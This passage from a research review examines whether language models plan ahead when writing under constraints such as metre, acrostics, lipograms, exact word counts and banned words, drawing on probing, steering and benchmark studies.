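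Internal measurements could test more directly whether the instruction's effect fades. An experimenter could ask Gemma-3-27B, which responds to patching at the newline, for 20 lines of blank verse. After each odd-numbered line, where a couplet would need a rhyme next, the experimenter would copy the newline activation into a neutral run and count the resulting rhymes. If the model plans rhymes out of habit, the copied activation should already produce them after line one. If the instruction's effect fades, rhymes should be rare at first and become more common later in the poem.

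### Whether the model can hear the form

If a model rhymes when asked for blank verse, a lack of information about rhyme is a weak explanation. A model that reliably pairs "light" with "night" has some information about which words rhyme, even if it has only memorised common pairs, and it could use that information to avoid rhyming.

Short lines are a harder case. Davis repeatedly asked ChatGPT for iambic dimeter, which has four syllables per line, but got lines of three. In the last attempt, the model specified four syllables per line and then wrote 16 lines of three, such as "Morning brew" and "Toast anew". If the model simply couldn't count syllables, its errors should have varied more. The lines also have the two stresses that dimeter requires and lack only the unstressed syllable at the start. The model may have been writing towards a familiar two-beat pattern without being able to detect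 that each line was a syllable short.

ChatGPT's attempts to *scan* verse (mark the stresses and count the feet) support the second half of that explanation. It described a poem in dimeter first as tetrameter and then as trimeter. In another conversation, Davis asked for lines alternating between four and five feet, rhymed ABAB. ChatGPT labelled its lines "tetrameter" and "pentameter" in turn, matching the request, but they all had about four feet and rhymed AABB, which is its default form.

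Identifying a verse form is easier than scanning it. According to *Poller* (2026), earlier tests on English poems found that models accurately recognise fixed forms such as sonnets, sestinas and pantoums, whether or not the poems are well known. But a model can often recognise a sestina from its repeated words and a sonnet from its 14 lines, without detecting the stresses. When a model fails to write in a requested metre, researchers should test whether it can scan new lines in that metre, to find out whether it can't detect the metre or is writing in another one out of habit. If it scans the lines correctly, it has the information but isn't using it when it writes.

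Syllables are easier to count in Chinese verse because each character is one syllable. The models still wrote the wrong version of a form, so trouble with counting syllables can't explain every error. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tones are much harder for models than structure, but their scoring exaggerates the difference. A poem with the wrong structure automatically scores zero for tone, so a model's tone score can never exceed its structure score. When DeepSeek-R1 had only the name of the form, it scored 56.7% for structure and 53.1% for tone, so about 94% of the characters in its correctly structured poems had an acceptable tone (53.1/56.7).

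### Whether examples help

If a few examples are enough to correct a model, it must have been able to write the form already. Sawicki and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt containing 17 Whitman poems, the most that would fit. The examples helped, since about a quarter of the new poems departed from rhymed, regular stanzas, but most still followed that default.

The poems in that quarter superficially resembled Whitman's, but a classifier trained to tell GPT-4's imitations from the real poems made only one mistake in 200. Since roughly a quarter of the imitations were no longer in the default form, the classifier must have relied on other differences as well. Its accuracy fell to 61.5% on imitations by a smaller, older GPT-3 model with extra training on Whitman's poems. Guessing would score 50%. A weaker model could thus come closer to the style after training than GPT-4 could from instructions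 and examples, so GPT-4's rhymed quatrains are unlikely to be due to a lack of ability. The later training that turned GPT-4 into an assistant may have narrowed its style.

Familiar examples may work better than new ones. ChatGPT failed to write four-syllable lines after Davis showed it two of his own poems that contain them. But it succeeded on the first attempt when the example was "The sun, whose rays" from Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Mikado*. Its poem began "The toast, whose sides / Are crisp, not fried", closely following the song's wording. The chatbot could produce the rhythm by adapting lines it had learned, but apparently not by applying a rule about syllables.

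Further training can teach a model to write in a requested metre. With the same wording in the prompt, Yehia-7B used the requested Arabic metre, one of 13, only 26.5% of the time before it was trained on classical poems and 95.2% of the time afterwards. The result is less clear for rare versions of each metre. Abbas and colleagues report that their classifier more often labelled poems in rare versions as the most common version, so the error could be in either the poems or the classifier. Some systems instead enforce the metre from outside the model. *Chandomitra* (2025), a project on Sanskrit verse, uses constrained decoding, in which software restricts the tokens a model may choose. A poem produced this way can be metrically correct even if the model represented no metre.

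An invented form would test whether a model can apply a rule it didn't learn in training. The Chinese form "Gazing South of the River" has five lines of 3, 5, 7, 7 and 5 characters. An experimenter could keep the total of 27 characters but ask for lines of 5, 3, 7, 5 and 7. A model that can follow the rule will write lines of the requested lengths. One that relies on the familiar pattern should return to the original lengths, and one that can't keep count should produce lengths that match neither pattern.

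## Which letter constraints need lookahead, and how well do models meet them?

An invented verse form tests whether a model can follow a rule that it hasn't learned as a pattern. Rules about letters test the same thing in prose, and a short program can usually check whether a text obeys them. In an *acrostic*, the first letters of the lines or sentences spell a word. In a *terminal acrostic*, the last letters of the lines do. A *lipogram* leaves out a particular letter. Ernest Vincent Wright wrote *Gadsby* (1939), a novel of more than 50,000 words, without the letter "e". He tied down the "e" key on his typewriter, but a few still appear in the book, as Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues note in *Gatsby without the 'E'* (2025).

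### What lookahead adds

A writer needs *lookahead* when the best next word depends on what the rule will allow later. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, define an ideal way to write under a rule. It takes the model's own probabilities for whole texts, removes every text that breaks the rule, and scales up the rest. For a single token, this means that

ideal probability of a token ∝ usual probability of the token × chance that the rest of the text will obey the rule after it,

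where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second factor is the lookahead. If it is about the same for every token that the rule allows at this point, the model can ignore it.

In an acrostic on "DREAM", the first line can start with any word beginning with "D", and that choice has almost no effect on whether the second line can start with "R". A model can therefore meet the constraint one line at a time, as long as it keeps track of which letter comes next.

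Fixing the last letter of each line can require more lookahead. *CTGBench*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Weng, Weng and Cheng, gives the example of five tips for young adults whose last letters spell "FRUIT". Some of these letters are easy to reach without a plan. A model that has already written "Invest in" can still finish with "yourself", and many words end in "r" or "t". But few English words end in "i". "Learn to cook more than spaghetti" would work, but only if the model has turned to food before it reaches the last word. The lookahead required therefore depends on the letters, and a model could pass a test that used only common endings by improvising.

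A lipogram bans a letter from every word. A model could follow this rule without lookahead by rejecting each word that contains the letter, but a permitted word can lead to a point where every natural continuation breaks the rule.

### A dead end after "is a"

Suppose a model has to say what a vet is without using the letter "e", and has written "A doctor for animals is a". It has followed the rule so far, but the sentence now needs the name of the profession, and both "vet" and "veterinarian" contain an "e". The model can break the rule, misspell the word, or change direction, as in "A doctor for animals is a common sight on farms", which has no "e" but doesn't define a vet.

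The trouble began with the article, because "animal doctor", which avoids "e" and names the profession, though not very informatively, can't follow "a". Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "is" the model's usual probability is 0.80 for "a" and 0.10 for "an", and that the rest of the sentence would avoid "e" 2% of the time after "a" and 30% of the time after "an". A filter that checks one word at a time accepts both articles, so "a" gets 0.80 / 0.90, or 89%, of their combined probability. The ideal weights are 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016 for "a" and 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 for "an", which would give "a" only 35%.

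Melcer and colleagues show the same distortion in a smaller example. A model writes two letters, each equally likely to be A or B, and the rule forbids AA. Ideally, AB, BA and BB should each appear a third of the time. With a filter, half of the texts still start with A and must continue with B, so AB appears half the time. AB would appear just as often even if the model normally wrote B after A only once in 10,000 times.

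They then asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to do five short writing tasks, each without one of the five vowels. With no tokens blocked, the model used the banned letter in all 25 replies. When software blocked every token that would introduce the letter, the replies left it out but often read badly. In instructions for tying a tie, written without "i", the model called the tie a "necktube" and measured it in "unches". In other replies, it dropped letters from words or replaced them with Cyrillic lookalikes.

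Melcer and colleagues propose a method in which the software steps back when the model breaks the rule, usually to a recent point where several continuations were likely, and lets the model try again. Human raters gave these replies an average of 4.52 out of 5 for quality, against 3.56 with the simple filter and 4.68 with no restriction. On average, the method ran the model 4.2 times for every token it kept. Stepping back can thus replace looking ahead, since the same model wrote readable lipograms once it could leave dead ends, without getting any better at foreseeing them.

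### How tokens hide spelling

To meet a constraint on the letter "e", even a model that looks ahead needs information about which words contain it. The model receives each token as an arbitrary number rather than a string of letters, so it has to learn the token's spelling from its training text. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) mentions the best-known consequence, which is that large models used to answer that "strawberry" contains two r's. The same word can also correspond to different tokens depending on its capitalization and whether a space precedes it, and the model has to associate all of them with one spelling.

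Tokenization also causes problems for filters. If a tokenizer splits "surgeon" into "surg" and "eon", a filter that bans the letter "e" will accept the first token and block the second, leaving the model partway through a word. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023) warns that many such filters severely impair a model's ability to write rare words, because these tend to consist of several tokens.

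Models spell the first letter of a token more accurately than later ones. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four open models of about 7 billion parameters to spell out tokens of at least five letters. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, and accuracy declined for later letters. The researchers also trained probes on the tokens' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. In three of the models, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time and were less accurate for each later one. The models seem to reconstruct the later letters in their higher layers.

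A rule about first letters should therefore be easier than one about last letters, even if both require the same lookahead. (Hiraoka and Inui counted positions from the start of the token, so they did not test last letters specifically.) If a model fails to end its tips in F, R, U, I and T, it may not have looked ahead, or it may not have had the words' last letters available when it chose them. To separate these explanations, a test could require the last word of each sentence to start with a given letter.

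### Acrostics at both ends of a sentence

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, includes such a test. The benchmark covers 36 kinds of constraint, all checked by programs, and 15 models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. Its terminal acrostic asks for, say, five sentences whose last words begin with S, P, A, R and K. When a prompt contained only one constraint, the average pass rates included these:

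| Constraint | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| The first letters of the sentences spell a word | 99% |
| Every sentence begins with a given letter | 93% |
| The first words of the sentences are in alphabetical order | 91% |
| The last word of each sentence is the first word of the next | 86% |
| A given letter appears nowhere | 47% |
| The first letters of the sentences' last words spell a word | 39% |

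Both kinds of acrostic depend on the first letters of words, so hidden spelling can't easily explain the gap of 60 percentage points between them. The task in the fourth row also involves last words, but it lets the model end a sentence with any word and copy that word into the next sentence. Models have much more trouble when the rule fixes the ending in advance.

Training data could also explain the gap. Ordinary acrostics are a common classroom exercise and terminal ones are rare, so models have seen more of the ordinary kind. Much weaker systems could write ordinary acrostics. *Acrostic Poem Generation* (2020) reports that a small neural model could write poems on a given acrostic word with only a slight loss of fluency, though it relied on a separate model for its rhymes.

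Performance also varies widely between models. Grok 4.1 met the terminal acrostic 0.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 98.4% of all prompts with a single constraint, so the low averages reflect the weaker models more than the strongest one. There appear to be no published results of this kind for models released in late 2026.

The 47% for lipograms is low considering that the benchmark banned only the fifth to fifteenth most common letters, and so never "e". Some models declined to try, which counted as a failure. Vasileva also gave the models impossible prompts, such as one that banned "e" but required the word "telephone". In these conflicts, the models included the required word in 73% of cases and never kept to the letter ban. A required word gives the model something definite to write, whereas a ban only removes options. The chatbots that kept rhyming when asked for blank verse were also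 failing to follow a ban.

### Does failure show a lack of planning?

Weng and colleagues attribute failures on constrained writing to "planning myopia", and say that language models generate text without any built-in means of looking ahead. Their benchmark sorts constraints into *local* ones, which a model can supposedly check from the preceding words, *global* ones, which concern the whole text, and *hybrid* ones, which combine the two. They tested five models on 1,837 prompts, checking 97% of them with programs and the rest with a language model. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, is the product of each model's local and global pass rates. This is the pass rate to expect on hybrid prompts if the two parts failed independently.

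| Model | Local | Global | Hybrid | Hybrid if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9% | 11.1% | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.3% | 22.8% | 13.1% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.2% | 15.0% | 13.1% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6% | 24.6% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.2% | 45.2% | 25.1% | 34.4% |
| Average | 60.2% | 23.7% | 14.7% | 15.5% |

On average, the low hybrid scores are close to what models would get if they failed each constraint independently, so the scores don't show that planning for two things at once adds difficulty. Only Claude Opus 4.6 scores clearly lower than this estimate. The estimate is rough because the hybrid prompts don't reuse exactly the same constraints, but Vasileva measured this directly and found that failures on different constraints within a response were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07.

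The drop from local to global is harder to interpret, because the two categories don't separate rules that need lookahead from rules that don't. The global prompts include a poem whose lines begin with the letters of "GALAXY", which a model can write line by line. They also include exact word counts, where a model can fail because it loses count. The local prompts include lipograms, where earlier word choices can leave a model with no good next word that avoids the banned letter.

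Another local rule requires every word to end in "-ly". Weng and colleagues quote an answer by Claude Opus 4.6, "Yearly supply naturally flows slowly, steadily, orderly, downwardly", in which only "flows" breaks the rule. After "Yearly supply naturally", the sentence needs a verb, and few verbs end in "-ly". To avoid this, the model would have had to choose a different subject, or a verb such as "multiply", before committing to the sentence. The paper prints the same answer again under a different prompt, so it is safer as an illustration than as data. The published scores aren't broken down by type of rule, so we can't tell from them how the models did on acrostics alone.

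Weng and colleagues also trained the two Llama models on correct answers. The smaller model improved by 19.4 percentage points on local prompts but only 3.3 on global ones. The larger model gained 6.2 points on local prompts and lost 1.3 on global ones. They conclude that copying correct answers teaches surface patterns but not planning. But the results would look much the same if the training had failed to teach counting.

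Each reply also had a 512-token limit, which left little room for drafts. The benchmark is therefore a better measure of single attempts than of what the models could achieve with more effort.

### Finding words by their letters

Writing a lipogram requires finding words without the banned letter and fitting them into sentences. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025, revised 2026) tested something close to the first task alone, using 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles. The player gets seven letters and lists words of at least four letters that use only those seven and include a specified one. For example, if the letters are A, G, I, L, N, O and W, and W is required, "wagon" counts but "along" doesn't.

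They ran 39 configurations of models from three families, varying the model's size, whether it reasoned in writing first, and how many tokens it could use. The best configurations of each family were similar in *precision*, the share of listed words that were correct, but not in *recall*, the share of correct words that the model found:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
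| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 68% | 0.761 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 57% | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 23% | 0.343 |

Scores differed more between model families than between model sizes within a family. Increasing Qwen's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters raised its combined score from 0.187 to 0.343, which was still less than half of GPT-5-mini's score.

In all 39 configurations, no final answer contained a word with a letter outside the permitted seven. In lipograms, however, models often use forbidden letters. A model can drop any candidate from a word list without consequences, but a half-written sentence may need one particular word that contains a forbidden letter. This suggests that such dead ends cause many lipogram failures and that trouble detecting letters causes fewer. It isn't proof, because the two tests used mostly different models and the puzzles state the permitted letters rather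 than the forbidden ones.

The models also missed words that people find easy. Across the configurations, they missed "data" 94% of the time, though 91% of human players found it, sometimes with the help of the game's hints. They missed "papa" 96% of the time and "illicit" 98%. Tuck and Verma suspect that models favour typical letter patterns and pass over odd ones, which would explain the misses by habit. But all ten words on their list of missed words repeat a letter, so the models may instead have used each letter only once, as in an anagram, although the prompt said that letters could repeat. Comparing equally common words with and without repeated letters would help to decide between these explanations.

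### Drafting and checking

Written reasoning improved the results of every model that Tuck and Verma tested both with and without it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised precision by 41 percentage points and recall by 21. All the Qwen models also gained more in precision than in recall. So reasoning helped more by removing wrong words than by finding more correct ones. Claude listed 19% fewer words when it reasoned first, and its combined score roughly doubled.

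A larger reasoning budget didn't always help. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept improving as their budgets grew, but the two smallest Qwen models stayed the same and the 14B model got worse. The score of the 30B model, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, rose from 0.058 to 0.310 when its budget went from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. With too small a budget, it did worse than much smaller models.

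Vasileva tested planning and checking separately on prompts that combined several constraints. Telling three models to plan before writing did not let them handle more constraints than a control with the same token budget. Asking models to check and revise their answers raised the share of fully correct answers by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but had no effect for Claude 4.7 Opus. A larger token budget alone raised the number of constraints at which DeepSeek failed more than half of the prompts from three to five. These prompts all combined constraints, so a written plan might still help when a terminal acrostic is the only constraint.

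Software can also enforce a letter constraint, as it did when Balasubramanian and colleagues rewrote F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* without the letter "e". When they only told their models to avoid the letter, the models often deleted it from words instead of choosing different words. So they gave more explicit instructions, trained the models to paraphrase, and blocked every token containing an "e". Their software also followed 20 possible continuations at a time (beam search) and chose the rewrite closest in meaning to the original. The finished text has no "e", but the filter guarantees this regardless of how well the model understood the instruction.

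Some phrases in the text were easier to replace than others. Llama 3 8B's version turns the narrator's "father" into "my dad", which keeps the meaning, but it changes the place when Fitzgerald's narrator comes back "from the East", writing "Coming back to India last fall" instead. On a scale where the original scores 1, the whole rewrite scored 0.71 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a version that only deleted every "e". In a sample of 200 paragraphs, leaving out the beam search and the final selection lowered the score only from 0.69 to 0.68, so exploring several continuations at once added little by this measure. The choice of letter mattered more. Banning any one of the 16 least common letters changed the meaning little, but banning more common ones changed it further.

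### What a success is worth as evidence

A long passage without "e" is very unlikely to occur by accident. In the original *Gatsby*, 37.5% of words contain the letter. If words were independent, a 20-word passage would avoid it with probability 0.625²⁰, or about one in 12,000. Training data also contains few examples to copy. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* presents a dataset of all known book-length English works without "e", and even models trained further on e-less text occasionally broke the rule. If a model writes a fluent e-less paragraph on request, the instruction must have changed its choice of words, because habits learned in training are a poor explanation.

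But it may have changed them only one at a time. The instruction account also requires the model to represent a suitable target early and write towards it, and a finished lipogram can't show that. A model that drafts a sentence, detects an "e" and tries again follows the instruction without any implicit plan, much like the software that backtracks from dead ends. A success therefore counts as evidence about planning only if the model wrote the text in one pass, without written reasoning, retries or a filter.

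An ordinary acrostic is weak evidence of planning even then, because the form is familiar and the constraint applies only to the next word, so the model needs no earlier target. A terminal acrostic, which fixes the last letter of each line, is better evidence when those letters rarely end words. The form is less familiar, and the model has to lead up to a suitable word. If a model reliably did this with words such as "spaghetti" in a single pass, it would probably not be improvising.

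Direct evidence would have to come from inside the model, but no known study probes or steers a model while it writes an acrostic or a lipogram. In the closest experiment, Dunefsky and colleagues told the model which word to end a sentence with, so it did not have to find a word that satisfied a rule about letters.

The vet example suggests a simple test. The prompt would ask the model to complete "Someone who treats sick cows is" without written reasoning, and the instruction would ban one letter from the model's answer:

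| Banned letter | Answers ruled out | Answer still available |
|---|---|---|
| "e" | "a vet", "a veterinarian" | "an animal doctor" |
| "i" | "a veterinarian", "an animal doctor" | "a vet" |

The two prompts differ by one letter, and neither mentions any of the answers. If the instruction sets the target, banning "e" should make "an" more likely before the model writes any of the noun. If the model plans the usual word and checks its spelling only on reaching it, it should write "a" under both bans and reach the dead end under the first. As in the "otter" test, the experimenter would then suppress the planned noun to confirm that it caused "an". Maar and colleagues found that steering planned nouns worked best in the middle layers, usually at the last word of the question, so it would be sensible to start there.

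## Do length limits and banned words change the plan before writing begins?

A ban on one letter can force a model to choose a different noun, as in the vet example, while length limits and bans on whole words or punctuation marks can affect an entire reply. Researchers can also use these broader constraints to study planning by asking the same question with and without the constraint and comparing the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it writes anything.

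### Predicting a reply before it begins

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict six properties of a reply from the activations at the end of the prompt. They used instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, along with their base versions.

| Property to predict | What the prompt asked for | Success rate from guessing |
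|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | An answer to a user's question | (no correlation) |
| Number of reasoning steps | A step-by-step solution to a maths problem | (no correlation) |
| Which of four animals appears | A sentence that adds a new animal to a story | 25% |
| Which of five options the model picks | A short explanation, then a choice | 20% |
| Whether the model's answer is correct | An analysis, then a choice | 50% |
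| Whether the model judges a claim correctly | A discussion, then a verdict | 50% |

The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones for the tuned models, and less strongly for the base models. In the other four tasks, the probes did better than guessing for both kinds of model. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal test on Llama-3-8B, their probes scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with about 0.25 for guessing.

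None of these prompts stated the property the probe had to predict. In the length task, the tuned models received only a question, such as why oceans matter to the global ecosystem, so the probe was predicting how long the model's answer to such a question usually is. When Dong and colleagues asked the tuned models to estimate this length before answering, their estimates were only slightly better than useless.

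Dong and colleagues count a successful prediction as planning, although they leave open whether the representations influence the reply. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model hasn't necessarily planned the future output that a probe can decode. In their example, a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, so a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model only has to add two each time. Their patching test on the animal task, described earlier, supports the objection, because in most cases the patch didn't change the animal.

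In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) asked models to count down to zero from a number of up to 300, a task much like the counting example. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the length of the reply with an average error of 5 tokens, compared with 150 for always guessing the median. On ordinary questions, such probes had 57% to 88% of the error from guessing. The probes were most accurate on a task that needs no plan for length, since the model can subtract one each time and stop at zero.

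The wording of a question also predicts much of the answer's length. On school maths problems, guessing the median length missed by 58.7 tokens on average, a simple formula based on the prompt's words and length missed by 50.5, and the probe missed by 42.3. The formula uses nothing from inside the model, yet it accounts for half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median. Length also depends partly on chance. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten replies to the same prompt, the lengths typically differed from their median by 30 tokens or more.

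### An early estimate and a running count

A model could control its length by setting a total before it starts, or by keeping count as it writes and stopping based on that count. Merzouk and colleagues compared two probes, one for each possibility. The first predicts the total from the end of the prompt, and the researchers subtract one from that prediction for every token the model writes. The second predicts the remaining length anew at every token.

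Suppose the true counts of remaining tokens in a short reply are 4, 3, 2 and 1. An early estimate that starts at 9 gives 9, 8, 7 and 6, so it is wrong by five tokens throughout. A running count of 6, 3, 4 and 1 goes up and down, but its average error is only one token.

These are the average errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens:

| Task | Guessing the median | Early estimate | Running count |
|---|---|---|---|
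| Counting down to zero | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| School maths | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Competition maths | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| Trivia | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |
| Multiple choice with reasoning | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |

In 13 of 20 combinations of model and task, the running count was better than the early estimate by more than one token. In those cases, the activations during writing contained information about the remaining length that the early estimate lacked. On trivia, the early estimate was hardly better than guessing, so most of the length information the probe could detect emerged as the model wrote.

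Unlike an early estimate, a running count can also rise. In Qwen3-4B, it rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction, but fell by about one at comparable points elsewhere. The model may have represented the extra work ahead, but Merzouk and colleagues point out that the probe may just have learned to add tokens whenever "Wait" appears.

Models also represent how much they have already written. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, had models shorten sentences and trained a small network to predict the number of tokens written so far. In Llama-2-7B, its predictions from the second attention layer explained 95% of the variation when the prompt stated no length and 99% when it did. This count isn't a target, because it covers only tokens already written, but a model that also represents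 a limit could compare the two and stop at the right point without estimating anything in advance.

Multiplying the values of a few of these length-related units by a negative number made the summaries longer. Multiplying the values by a positive number made the summaries shorter, at least when the prompt gave both the original length and the number of tokens to keep. Moon and colleagues had to do this at every token of the summary, because changing the units only at the first token didn't control the length. This fits a model that monitors its length as it writes, but it's weak evidence against a length target set before writing begins, because the researchers had chosen units that track the tokens already written.

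Merzouk and colleagues steered length using the direction from their running-count probe. In the best of three layers, replies to maths problems ranged from 0.65 to 1.21 times their normal length. The researchers also steered at every position, so the result doesn't show that an estimate at the end of the prompt controls the length. They didn't test a random direction for comparison. They avoid the word "plan" because they haven't shown that the model uses the estimate.

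Reasoning models provide stronger evidence of an early influence on length. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted the number of reasoning tokens from activations at the marker that opens the written reasoning. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in models of several sizes. They then steered the models using the average difference in activations between hard and easy maths questions. Adding this difference lengthened the reasoning and subtracting it had the opposite effect, partly by changing the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. But because the steering direction comes from a contrast in difficulty, it may represent how hard the question is, with the length following as the model works through the problem. The experiments also used no instructions about length.

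### When the prompt states a length

An exact word count is harder to meet than a limit. A model that has written six words of an eight-word answer has to finish the sentence in exactly two more. That may be impossible if it hasn't prepared for the ending, even if it has kept a running count.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They expressed the same requirement in several ways, with these results for 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

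| Instruction | Correct length | Average error in words |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% | 2.96 |

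The six instructions had different success rates even though people who read them agreed on what they required, which suggests that the instruction alone does not set the target. Zhan and colleagues attribute the differences to several factors, including negation, sentence length and the position of the number. Familiarity may also matter, since the three most successful instructions all contain the phrase "exactly N words". In a separate comparison of nine models, a positive instruction that broke up the phrase ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N") lowered the success rate from 54.9% to 36.7%. Models may have learned to respond to a common formula more reliably than to its meaning, though nobody has tested this explanation separately.

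With the plain instruction, the average error of 0.71 words includes the 49.5% of answers with no error, so the incorrect answers missed by about 1.4 words on average (0.71 / 0.505). Errors this small suggest that the models aimed for roughly the right length and then miscounted or failed to end the sentence in time. With the least successful instruction, the incorrect answers missed by about 4.2 words on average (2.96 / 0.711), which is a large error when the longest requested answer is 12 words. The models may often have aimed for the wrong length in this case, although a few very long answers could also have raised the average.

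Models differ widely in whether they keep longer texts under a limit. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, cut off each written brief at 3,000 words. All 50 briefs by GPT-6 Astra had between 2,146 and 2,504 words, but 39 of the 50 by Claude Fable 5.1 and 27 of the 30 by Claude Opus 5 ran over the cap. GPT-6 Astra may have aimed to stay below the cap, or 2,300 words may just be its usual length for such a brief. Running the same tasks with different caps would show which.

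*LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark of length instructions, describes a comparison that changes only the number in the prompt, for example from 256 to 8,192 words, and tracks the probability of the marker that ends the model's reply. The results are exploratory and concern the model's behaviour while it writes. To test whether the number changes an early estimate of the reply's length, researchers could train a probe on questions with no stated length and apply it to the same questions with different limits.

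But such a probe might not transfer. Merzouk and colleagues trained running-count probes on counting tasks, where the prompt fixes the length, and these probes never beat guessing on ordinary questions. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat guessing on the counting tasks in 10 of 18 cases. Models may therefore represent requested and habitual lengths in only partly the same way. Or the counting probes may have relied on the number in the prompt, and ordinary questions don't contain one.

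### When a ban shortens the answer

Models usually follow a ban on particular words. *Don't Say It!* (2026) describes a version of the game Taboo in which a model must describe a word without using certain related words. When models weren't told which words to avoid, they followed the rules in only 24.7% to 34.0% of descriptions. Listing the forbidden words in the prompt greatly reduced the errors.

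But a ban can also change parts of the answer that it doesn't mention. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave seven instruction-tuned models 40 requests, such as explaining gradient descent or comparing sources of energy. They added one of eight restrictions to each request, for example "Do not use any commas in your response." Others banned colons, bullet points or the word "the".

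In blind comparisons, other language models then rated how thoroughly the restricted and unrestricted answers covered the topic. The restrictions lowered these ratings by 14% to 48%, depending on the model and the judge. Ten human evaluators found similar losses for the three models they assessed. In a smaller check, the restricted answers contained only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones, so the models had left out information as well as any padding. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and the results may not hold for current ones.

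In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B explained vaccines in 402 words when it could write freely and in 55 words without "the". The researchers then had the model rewrite its free answer without "the", and the result had 323 words. They repeated this with ten requests and two bans, on commas and on "the":

| Model | Loss of thoroughness, all restrictions | Length kept when writing directly | Length kept when rewriting | Best probe score (R²) |
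|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.4% | 52% | 91% | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 49% | 96% | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48.1% | 13% | 59% | 0.93 |

The last column shows how much of the variation in length a probe could predict from the end of the prompt, where 1 is a perfect score. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models could write long answers under the restrictions but didn't plan to. They trace the problem to instruction tuning, because the base models showed no consistent loss. Under the same restrictions, ratings fell by 8% for base Llama and 11% for base Mistral, and rose by 7% for base Qwen.

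### Was the shorter answer planned?

The rewriting test shows that most of the shortening isn't due to a lack of ability, except perhaps for Qwen without commas, where rewriting recovered only 40% of the length. The test doesn't show that the model had planned a short answer, because when rewriting, the model had a full draft to work from and an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive. The prompts for writing directly didn't include that instruction. Adding "be comprehensive" to them would show how much of the recovery came from those words.

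The probe scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers combined 40 unrestricted prompts with 80 that banned commas or "the". The bans made the answers much shorter, so a probe could predict length fairly well just by detecting whether the prompt contained a ban.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If Qwen's average length without a ban is set to 100, its averages in the rewriting test are 9 without commas and 16 without "the". The variance between these three averages is about 1,710. Suppose the lengths under each condition have a standard deviation of 15 (an invented figure), or a variance of 225. A probe that detected only the ban would then score 1,710 / (1,710 + 225), or 0.88. For Mistral, with averages of 100, 46 and 57, the same calculation gives 0.71. The score would therefore be higher when the bans shortened the text more, as it was in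 the study, even if the probe had found no plan.

Two other details fit this explanation. Qwen's probe already scored 0.77 at the first layer tested, where the model has done little processing beyond the prompt's wording. In the base models, the bans had no consistent effect, so detecting one would have helped little, and the probes did worse than guessing the average. However, the base models had only 30 samples, compared with 120 for the tuned ones. A better test would train and score the probe on prompts that all contain the same ban.

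The short answer could also arise after writing begins. Llama opened its explanation of gradient descent with a bold heading when there was no ban, but with "Gradient descent is a way to find" when there was one. A heading usually introduces a long, structured article, while a plain definition can introduce a short paragraph, so the first few words may have led the model towards a different length. In another test, Qwen's answers shrank from an average of 448 words to 113 when it was told only to leave out openings such as "Certainly!" and "Great question!". If a model under a ban wrote a long answer after the experimenter supplied the opening it normally uses without the ban, the ban had not fixed the length in advance.

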